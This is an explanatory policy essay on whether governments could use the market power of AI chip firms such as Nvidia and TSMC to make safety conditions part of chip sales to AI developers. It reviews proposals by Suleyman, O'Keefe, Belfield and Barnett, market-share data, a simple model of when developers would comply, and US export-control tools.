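# Using chip firms' market power to make AI developers safer: how governments, non-profits and universities could press for conditions on sales

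## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few firms design those chips, manufacture them or build the machines that manufacture them. One proposal for making AI safer relies on this concentration. A government may be unable to regulate every AI developer (a company or laboratory that trains advanced models) directly, because some developers are abroad or because its legislature will not pass a law. It can still press the firm that they all buy from to make safe conduct a condition of sale. The firm could, for instance, supply chips only to developers that agree to let outsiders test their models before release. A developer that refused would have to look for another supplier, so the threat is weaker when good alternatives exist.

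A sale on such terms is a conditional sale. The seller occupies a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain that few firms control and most users must pass through. Non-profits and universities could also press these firms, but they cannot grant or refuse an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled product abroad.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Large data centres are also hard to hide, computing power is easy to measure, and the supply chain is extremely concentrated. The paper argued that governments could use these properties to see who is training what, influence who gets to build which systems, and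 enforce rules. Conditional sales are a form of enforcement. The paper's nineteen authors recommended no particular policy and disagreed about which ones would be desirable. They also warned that controls on chips could threaten privacy, concentrate power and give people a reason to evade the controls.

### The supply chain

The chain begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), only the Dutch company ASML could build machines that use it. ASML sells to the companies that run chip factories. *Lithography systems*, a report by the German news site heise online on ASML's 2025 results, lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among them.

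The next step is fabrication, where the leading firm is TSMC of Taiwan, which made about 90 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to O'Keefe. AI processors also need memory, and SK Hynix of South Korea, Micron and Samsung are major suppliers.

Nvidia, the leading chip designer, owns no chip factories. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), the company has TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai to assemble, test and package its products. Nvidia (2026) reported that its data-centre business took in $89.0 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026.

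Many of the chips then go to cloud providers, companies such as Amazon that own chips in data centres and rent out access to them. AI developers, such as OpenAI, are at the end of the chain.

The last two steps complicate the proposal. Nvidia's annual report describes model makers as using its hardware "hosted at" cloud providers, and its direct customers include server manufacturers, system integrators and distributors. Nvidia may therefore have no contract with the developer whose conduct matters. It could sell a chip to a server manufacturer, which sells it to a cloud provider, which rents it to the developer. For a safety rule to reach the developer, every contract along the way needs a flow-down clause, which obliges the buyer to impose the same rule on its own customers.

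### Suleyman's proposal and Nvidia's pledge

In an interview that the *Financial Times* published on 1 September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman argued that Washington should require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign "at least the voluntary commitments" that leading AI companies had made at the White House that July, and probably more (reported in Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’*). Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running a newer developer, Inflection AI.

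He reasoned that developers needed Nvidia's processors to train large language models, so the United States could impose its rules on everyone else in the field by controlling those processors. He called them "an incredibly practical chokepoint". He also rated the odds of Congress passing AI legislation as "very low", which partly explains why he tried to work through a supplier. He wanted the rules to reach beyond American companies, and Reuters described his aim as minimum global standards for the use of AI.

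The commitments themselves were modest. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. Signatories promised to:

- test models internally and with outside experts for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft;
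- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model released at the time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the announcement included no enforcement or compliance mechanism.

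Suleyman's plan would have added the missing penalty, because a company that refused to sign would get no chips. But a hospital, a car maker or a small developer with no plans to train a model beyond GPT-4 could have signed and changed almost nothing. For the few companies at the frontier, several promises, such as the one to "prioritize" research on societal risks, were too vague for a seller to judge whether a customer had kept them. Most of the safety benefit would have had to come from the extra terms Suleyman had in mind, which Gordon's account does not specify.

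He also had a commercial interest. Inflection had signed the commitments in July, so the mandate would have bound its competitors to promises it had already made. Nvidia had also invested in Inflection that June. These ties don't count against the argument, but they mean he was not neutral. Nvidia declined to comment to Gordon.

Nvidia did back the commitments eleven days after the interview. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists it in a second group of signatories with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. This group signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in which the promises about particular models covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The promises therefore covered new models from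 companies behind the frontier, which could improve their models for years without passing GPT-4.

The text gave Nvidia duties only as a maker of models, which is a sideline for the company. If Nvidia trained a model better than its previous best, it had to test that model and report on it. Nvidia took on no duties as a seller of chips, because the text has no clause on hardware, checking who a buyer is or terms of sale. The preamble did leave room for such a clause, since it recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development and invited them to add further commitments.

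Nvidia did not take up the invitation in its announcement. Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety* summarised the testimony that Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, gave to a Senate subcommittee the same day. Dally suggested that making sure exceptionally large new models are accurate and safe is a natural role for regulators. He said that developers set the limits of their models when they train them. He also mentioned free software that Nvidia offers for keeping AI applications within bounds, which customers may use or ignore. On this account, regulators and developers are responsible for safety, rather than the company that sells developers their chips.

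### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed applying the condition to the customer's country. He set out the idea in *Chips for Peace*, published on the legal site Lawfare in July 2024 and named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear technology. Under his plan, the United States and its democratic allies would set up an agreement that most other states could join if they accepted its terms.

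Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to a common standard aimed at preventing catastrophes. O'Keefe suggested starting with tests for specific dangerous capabilities. Models that had them would need safeguards or, in some cases, tighter restrictions, and the agreement would not cover other models. Governments could find the developers they had to regulate by monitoring which cloud customers used the most computing power. Members that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. Members would also act together to keep non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems, chiefly through cybersecurity rules and through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

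The package relies on the threat of exclusion. A central body would write the standards, each member state would put them into its own law, and inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, much as they do under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state that fell short would risk being expelled and so losing access to frontier hardware and software.

Under O'Keefe's plan, the developer's own government supervises it, and the chip firm only needs to know which countries it may sell to. Suleyman's plan would have required Nvidia at least to collect signatures. O'Keefe's approach avoids asking a commercial company to judge developers, a job it has little expertise in and even less desire to do. But it also requires many legislatures to pass AI laws, and working through a supplier was attractive partly because even one legislature was unlikely to do so.

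O'Keefe acknowledged several weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium does. Nobody knew whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Governments might be lenient with their own leading companies, or develop frontier systems themselves and be unwilling to regulate their own work. If China built an independent chip industry, the agreement would be seriously weakened unless China joined. Because members would share the benefits, a state could also join, collect its chips and leave. A later draft treaty with a more drastic purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a rule meant to limit that risk. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country that built factories and then withdrew could go on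 producing chips for years.

Legal commentary on *Chips for Peace* has been favorable but has questioned who should be a member. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, published by Harvard's law and technology journal, supports the framework but asks what the leading states would gain from sharing their best technology with countries that might give nothing back or might use it against them. It also warns that excluded states could learn to make their own chips and form a rival bloc. It therefore proposes inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. This makes sense for leverage, because a threat to withhold chips has the least effect on a country that will soon make its own. But it is hard to reconcile with an agreement that has democratic allies at its core, and O'Keefe left open whether to admit non-democracies.

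In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that governments domestically let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier training run only if it submits to oversight, which is close to what Suleyman wanted. Internationally, a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar large exports of the best chips to states without certified AI regulation. Belfield models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. He also argues that because chips go out of date within a few years, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying, so one large purchase does not free it from the seller. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, as many states have resented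 the division between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

Belfield and O'Keefe both co-wrote the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, so the academic case comes in large part from one circle, and agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks. Others have since taken the idea further. The US congressman Bill Foster, a Democrat, proposed time-limited licences to operate high-end chips. Foster (2025) argued in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that debating the conditions for such a licence would give discussions of AI safety a definite question to settle. Some campaigners would start further up the supply chain, with ASML.

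### Denial, revenue and safe conduct

Governments already intervene a good deal in the sale of AI chips, mostly to keep chips from rival states or to bring in money or investment. The proposal aims to make chip firms' customers act safely, so most existing interventions are not precedents for it, though they are easy to mistake for them.

US chip policy began with denying chips to other countries. Gordon reported that two days after Suleyman's interview appeared, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, described the policy on television as an attempt to choke China's military capacity. Both treated chips as a means of pressure, but Raimondo did not offer to restore China's supply if it changed its conduct. The broadest version of this policy was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided the world into close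 allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that were already under a ban, and a large group in between. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD obtained licences to sell certain chips to China, and the US government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that the chips were not advanced enough to matter much and that the worrying part was using export licences as leverage in deals with private companies. Nvidia says in its annual review that officials "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent or more but never published a regulation to that effect. It made about $60 million from the licensed sales, so the government's share would have been roughly $9 million, a tiny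 sum for a company with $216 billion in annual revenue. But the episode suggests how far a government can push a chip firm with a licence and no written rule.

The aims differ in what a refused buyer would have to do to get the chips. Under denial, it can usually do nothing, so a careful laboratory in China is refused while a careless one in an allied country is served. Under a revenue policy, somebody has to pay, and the government loses money whenever it blocks a sale, which gives it a reason not to enforce a safety rule strictly. Only a policy aimed at safe conduct lets the buyer get the chips by changing how it develops AI. Belfield relies on this difference to answer the charge that his agreement would antagonise China. He argues that existing controls shut the country out, while his agreement would give it a way back in.

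The aims can also conflict within a single policy. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, told the Commerce Department that export controls must keep China dependent on American hardware, protect American chip companies and limit China's AI capabilities. Selling China more chips serves the first goal but may undermine the third. None of the three goals concerns the safety of American developers, who have the most chips.

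Supporters of conditional sales see the existing controls as a foundation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites both the withdrawn Biden rule and the 15 percent deal as signs that the United States already makes access to chips conditional. It proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which manufacturers build tamper-resistant, auditable controls into the chips. The precedents show that a government can make a chip firm refuse a buyer or accept a financial term. But Suleyman, O'Keefe and Belfield all want developers to change how they train or test models in order to keep their supply of chips, and neither precedent involved that.

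## How much power do chip firms have over AI developers, and will it last?

A developer will accept a chip firm's conditions on how it trains its models only if it would struggle to buy chips elsewhere. Market shares give a first indication of how hard that would be. Published figures for Nvidia's share range from about 60 to 90 percent, mostly because they count different things.

### Market shares at each step

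The highest figure for Nvidia's market share is about 90 percent of AI accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run models. It comes from *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates of around 80 percent for high-end data-centre chips.

Nvidia's share is lower when measured by computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5 percent of the computing power that five leading makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. It measures shipments in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of these,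 Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

Google probably accounts for most of the gap. It designs its own accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and uses many of them itself, so a count of chips sold on the open market would leave those out. The lower figures are the better guide here, because a developer that can use a TPU has an alternative to Nvidia even if Google never sold that TPU.

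TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it probably understates TSMC's position in AI. O'Keefe put its share of advanced chips at about 90 percent in 2024. In the overall contract market, Samsung was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reported that SMIC's revenue grew 20 percent in one quarter.

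SMIC's growth does not yet threaten TSMC's hold on AI chips. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), a report on the same data for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, attributes SMIC's growth to personal computer makers stocking up early, orders for the supporting chips in AI servers and a memory shortage. Meanwhile, orders for AI processors kept TSMC's advanced production lines full.

Further up the supply chain, ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If one of them refused to sell to a chip designer, the designer could turn to the other two, provided they had spare capacity. A government that wanted to set conditions through memory sales would therefore need all three firms to apply them, and they are based in South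 Korea and the United States.

### What ties developers to Nvidia

Nvidia's large market share gives it power over its customers because most of them can't switch suppliers quickly. The chips themselves are only part of the reason they can't.

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, gives developers ready-made code for the complex calculations that AI needs. Koh explains that a company that builds on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, which makes switching laborious even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, adds that laboratories also train their people on Nvidia's software, and that AMD sold similar hardware for years and still lost the AI market. This probably constrains small developers more than large ones, because a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can pay engineers to rewrite its code.

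Nvidia also sells the cables and switches that connect AI chips. These matter almost as much as the chips, because training spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that networking has brought in 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips is by far most popular as a pre-wired rack of 72 processors. Broadcom, which designs chips and network equipment for other companies, offers an alternative. It began volume production of its latest switch chip in March 2026, while Nvidia's competing part was not due in volume until the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

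AI developers still depend on Nvidia because chips are scarce. TSMC's advanced production lines are full, and Nvidia has reserved capacity on them through a long partnership, according to 虎嗅网. A developer that prefers another company's chip needs that company to find room on the same lines. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can punish a customer by delivering late, without refusing any of its orders.

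Prices suggest how strong these ties are. A high-end Nvidia accelerator costs about $30,000, of which about 75 percent is gross profit. 虎嗅网 puts that margin about 20 percentage points above the nearest competitor's. Customers would not pay that much if they had an equally good alternative now, but the high margin also gives them a strong reason to create one.

### Which developers could train without Nvidia?

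Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column below is a judgement based on public information about each developer's supply.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Could it train without Nvidia? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Not yet |
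| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Probably |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Not yet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | No known alternative |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic could probably keep training frontier models if Nvidia cut them off, but with less computing power for a while. Google DeepMind already trains its models on Google's TPUs. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google and has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from makers other than Nvidia, according to 虎嗅网. Google still buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers, and both Google and Anthropic rent extra capacity from SpaceX.

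OpenAI is developing a chip called Jalapeno with Broadcom, and Meta is also working with Broadcom on its own designs. Neither appears able to replace Nvidia yet.

In China, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Koh says the chips are for running DeepSeek's models, which is easier than training them, so the plan doesn't show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on Huawei hardware. Huawei's output is also still small. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia.

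Alternatives to Nvidia's chips are growing fast. Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers. AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion, though Nvidia's was $89.0 billion. In November 2026, during a crisis in Nvidia's leadership, *'AI 제국' 흔들리자… 자체칩 개발 속도 높이는 구글·아마존·MS* (이, 2026) reported that Nvidia's customers were speeding up work on their own chips.

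Nearly all of these routes depend on the same factories. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, and Broadcom orders them from TSMC. Epoch AI notes that Google's and Amazon's chips need the same inputs as Nvidia's, namely advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins the two. TSMC needs ASML's machines. All five developers in the table would therefore still depend on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers if they left Nvidia. Huawei is the exception, because American export controls already shut it out of TSMC's factories.

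TSMC is much harder for AI developers to avoid than Nvidia, but it is also further from them in the supply chain. To impose a safety rule on Anthropic's use of TPUs, TSMC would need flow-down clauses requiring Broadcom and then Google to pass the rule on in their own contracts.

### Large buyers and chips already sold

Nvidia's biggest customers also have bargaining power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Oracle also design their own accelerators, so they can threaten to buy fewer from Nvidia. The threat is most credible from Google and Amazon, whose chips already ship in large numbers.

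OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If Nvidia wanted to cut off OpenAI, it would have to get those companies to stop renting to OpenAI, and its only threat would be to withhold chips from some of its own best customers. Concentrated ownership does have one advantage for a regulator, because if the five largest hardware owners did accept a safety rule for their tenants, a handful of contracts would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

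Chips already in service also limit the threat of refusing to sell, because they would keep running. Chip firms had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used fewer than 4 million of those. A developer that Nvidia refused to supply could in principle rent some of the others, although their owners have their own uses for many of them.

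This limit weakens quickly. The computing power that chip firms sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total in existence has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the total keeps growing at a rate between those two, today's chips will make up 30 to 40 percent of capacity in a year and 9 to 16 percent in two. That supports Belfield's point that a frontier developer has to keep buying chips.

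Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If a developer growing at that pace got no new chips for six months, it would end up with half the computing power it had planned to have by then. After one month, it would have about 11 percent less than planned.

### When would a developer comply?

A simple calculation shows how these facts combine. Suppose that accepting a safety condition costs a developer C. If it refuses, there is a probability p that the seller really does withhold chips. The developer then loses d months before it finds another supply, and each month's supply is worth V. A developer that cares only about money will accept the condition when

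C < p × d × V.

The numbers below are illustrative. In every row the condition costs $50 million.

| Situation | p | d (months) | V | Expected loss from refusing | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No good alternative | 10% | 6 | $400m | $240m | Complies |
| Rival chips available | 10% | 1 | $400m | $40m | Refuses |
| Seller rarely follows through | 2% | 6 | $400m | $48m | Refuses |
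| Very large developer, rival chips available | 10% | 1 | $3,300m | $330m | Complies |

In the first row, the developer complies even if the seller would carry out its threat only one time in ten. In the second, TPUs and AMD's chips are easier to get, and the same threat fails. With these numbers, the developer stops complying once it can replace the seller in less than about five weeks.

The value in the last row is based on Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This is only a rough guide to V. It overstates V because much of the money pays for chips that Anthropic would keep using after a refusal, but it could also understate V because a developer that falls behind its competitors may lose more than the price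 of the missing chips. Still, the row suggests that a short delay could worry the largest developers.

With the numbers in the first row, a developer would refuse any condition that costs it more than $240 million. Fifty million dollars might pay for outside testing and better security. But a rule that kept a finished model off the market for several months could cost a leading developer billions, which is more than it would accept with the numbers in any row of the table.

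It also assumes that a developer that accepts a condition will keep it. A developer could sign and then skip the tests. If the seller noticed only half the time, the chance of punishment for cheating would fall from 10 to 5 percent, and the expected loss in the first row would fall to $120 million.

### When would a chip firm set the condition?

The seller makes a similar comparison. Nvidia will set the condition a government requests when the penalty it expects for ignoring the request is larger than the losses it expects from complying. The penalty might be a fine or the loss of export licences, and the risk depends on how likely the government is to act. Complying would mean paying staff to check customers, giving up orders from those it refuses and perhaps losing later orders from customers who decide to design their own chips.

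While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by refusing a sale, because another customer will buy the chip. Its experience with China supports this. Epoch AI estimates that versions made for the Chinese market made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while exports were legal. The US government banned the last of those versions, the H20, in April 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the nine months to October 2025 was still $131.4 billion, more than in the whole previous fiscal year. If supply ever overtakes demand, Nvidia will lose a sale each time it refuses a customer, and it will resist conditions much harder.

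A chip firm's power also depends on the size of the customer. Nvidia would lose almost nothing by refusing to sell to a small laboratory, but could lose billions by refusing Microsoft or Meta. A threat to withhold chips is therefore least believable against the companies that supply the most advanced developers, who are the ones a safety rule most needs to reach. A government can make the threat more believable by imposing the same condition on every chip designer at once. A customer that Nvidia turned away could not then take its order to AMD, so Nvidia would have less reason to fear losing that customer.

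### The argument that the power is shrinking

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, thinks governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI at all. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), he considers a more drastic policy than conditional sales, in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather large groups of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. But he argues that steering AI development, for instance by requiring certain safety techniques, would require largely the same monitoring, so most of his worries apply to conditional sales too.

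Most AI computing power is in the United States, but one worry is that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly through both legal sales and smuggling. Smuggled chips may leave no records a government could use to find them later. Barnett thinks enough untracked chips could accumulate for somebody to carry out a large training run in secret, even if governments could still track the great majority of chips.

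Researchers are also learning to train models across many small groups of chips in different places, which would let a developer avoid rules that apply only to large data centres. And better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. If a model takes 100,000 processors to train today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. A seller might still notice an order for 11,000 processors but would not notice one for 28, so the case for urgency depends heavily on which rate is right.

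A finished model is even harder to control. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and a condition on chip sales could help only before then.

He also expects political obstacles to grow as societies come to depend on AI and the companies gain influence, although he thinks governments could reverse some of these obstacles. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse. He does not say when the opportunity will end. He thinks nobody can say how much spread is too much, and that governments may only discover afterwards that they have passed the limit, so he recommends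 acting early.

Part of his case for acting now is that the vast majority of AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, but that may be too optimistic. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest sites, some still under construction, account for only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Five companies own most of the chips, but they appear to spread them across many data centres.

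### Why the power may persist

Barnett worries mainly that someone will be able to train a dangerous model with few chips. Conditions on sales are usually aimed at a leading developer that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. Better algorithms help those competitors too, so the leader still needs more chips than they have. Between 2023 and 2026, algorithms improved greatly, yet Anthropic's annual spending on computing rose from $433 million to a rate of almost $40 billion. Chip firms could therefore keep their power over leading developers long after they lose any ability to stop a small group from training a model as capable as earlier leading ones.

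Barnett himself also considers it much easier to track the production of new chips than to find those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the factories' lithography machines and the chips' high-bandwidth memory. He adds that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. A year earlier, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) had relied on the same concentration to argue, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, that governments could pause the production of new AI chips worldwide, since there are only dozens of advanced factories and rival states could easily check that they had stopped.

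Nvidia's dominance has also been extending from training into inference, the running of finished models, according to Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*. Inference matters because it produces the revenue and because many of the new rival chips are designed for it. Nvidia will probably lose share to Google and others over the next few years. But TSMC's share of contract chipmaking is at a record high, and a move from Nvidia to Google would not reduce it.

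### Does using the power destroy it?

One objection to the proposal is that pressure drives customers away. A developer that fears losing its chips will look for a supplier that sets no conditions, so using the seller's power will make it disappear sooner.

The main evidence comes from China, where American export controls have created a protected market for Huawei and Cambricon. They now supply Chinese customers that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei is reportedly bringing forward its next generation of chips by several months and wants to compete worldwide. But Chinese chips have not fully replaced Nvidia's. According to Caro, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving systems containing Nvidia chips. Nobody would take that risk if Huawei's chips were just as good and plentiful.

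China is also an extreme case, because US policy was to deny it advanced chips. A developer offered a conditional sale can still buy chips by meeting the condition. If that costs $50 million, the developer has no reason to spend more than that to avoid it, and designing an advanced chip is likely to cost far more. The largest buyers already have a much stronger reason to leave Nvidia, which is the profit it makes on their purchases. At $30,000 a chip and a 75 percent gross margin, a company that buys a million accelerators pays Nvidia about $22.5 billion in gross profit. A $50 million condition would add about 0.2 percent to that.

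Uncertainty about future conditions could drive away more customers than the condition itself. A buyer that accepts outside testing this year may fear that next year it will be asked for a share of its revenue or a political favour. It might then spend a good deal to become less dependent on the chip firm, as insurance. The unwritten 15 percent deal over sales to China is a precedent that would justify this fear. A government that wanted to keep customers from leaving would do better to publish a short list of conditions and rarely change it.

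Where customers go also matters. An American developer that moves from Nvidia to Google's TPUs still uses chips made by TSMC, so the government loses no leverage if its rule also covers Google and Broadcom. A rule that covered only Nvidia would push developers to buy from Google, which competes with them in AI. It would be more serious if a developer in the Gulf or South-East Asia switched to Huawei, because neither Nvidia nor TSMC would then have any leverage over it. Conditions on foreign buyers therefore carry more risk than conditions on American ones, and the risk will grow as Huawei makes more chips.

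On balance, the risk that conditions will push AI developers to make their own chips is a reason to choose conditions carefully rather than to avoid them. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are already developing their own chips because Nvidia's are expensive and scarce, and they will continue whether or not sales carry safety conditions. Nvidia would therefore probably lose much of its power even if governments held back to preserve it.

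## What can a government use to make a chip firm set conditions?

The US government already decides where Nvidia may ship its best chips, and it can attach conditions to that permission. It does this through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It has much less power over sales inside the United States, where most leading developers are. The table lists the government's main instruments. The last column is a judgement about whether each one could make a chip firm's customers change how they develop AI.

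| Instrument | Who decides | What the chip firm could lose | Could it reach customers' safety practices? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export licence with conditions | BIS | Foreign sales, plus heavy fines | Yes, for chips that go abroad |
| Foreign direct product rule | BIS | American machines and software, plus heavy fines | Yes, for foreign-made chips that stay abroad |
| Share of revenue | The president | Export licences | No |
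| Tariff | The president | Profit on imported chips | Possibly, through exemptions |
| Public procurement | Federal agencies | Government orders | Mainly for developers that sell to the government |
| State shareholding | The government as an investor | A shareholder's support | Only with a large stake or a veto |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Fines, or prison for those responsible | Doubtful |
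| Voluntary accord | The firms that sign | Goodwill in Washington | Only if it covers sales |
| New statute | Congress | Whatever Congress chooses | Yes |

### Export licences

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS decides which products need a licence, for which destinations and on what terms. It can act without publishing a rule. It stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, by telling the company that it now needed a licence. A company that ships without permission risks a fine of up to twice the value of the sale, and the Act leaves companies few ways to challenge BIS in court.

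A licence can carry almost any condition that BIS can connect to national security or foreign policy. For example, BIS could license a sale to a foreign laboratory only if outside experts had tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. BIS would struggle to use the same grounds to defend a condition about a chatbot's effect on children. So far it has used conditions mainly to prevent diversion, the movement of chips to a user or country that is not allowed to have them.

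BIS has already made one chip firm investigate its customers. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Factories had largely relied on chip designers' own statements of how powerful their chips were. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule to change that, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. The rule covers every logic chip a factory makes with 16/14-nanometre technology or finer. The factory needs either an export licence or a statement of the chip's performance from a designer or packaging company that BIS trusts. It must also vet its design customers and report on them to BIS.

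This puts the burden of proof on the customer. If TSMC cannot get a reliable statement, it may be unable to export even a chip too weak to need a licence. TSMC reportedly went further than required and stopped shipping orders packaged in Chinese facilities, even when BIS had approved the packaging company. A chip firm will evidently check its customers if it might otherwise lose sales. But TSMC only has to establish who designed a chip and how powerful it is, and it can count transistors. Judging whether a laboratory had tested a model properly would be much harder.

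CSIS also doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce such rules. Exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes its chips on, and for small shipments BIS seemed to rely heavily on buyers to report their own totals. BIS already struggles to count chips, and a safety condition would add to its work.

### Chips that never touch American soil

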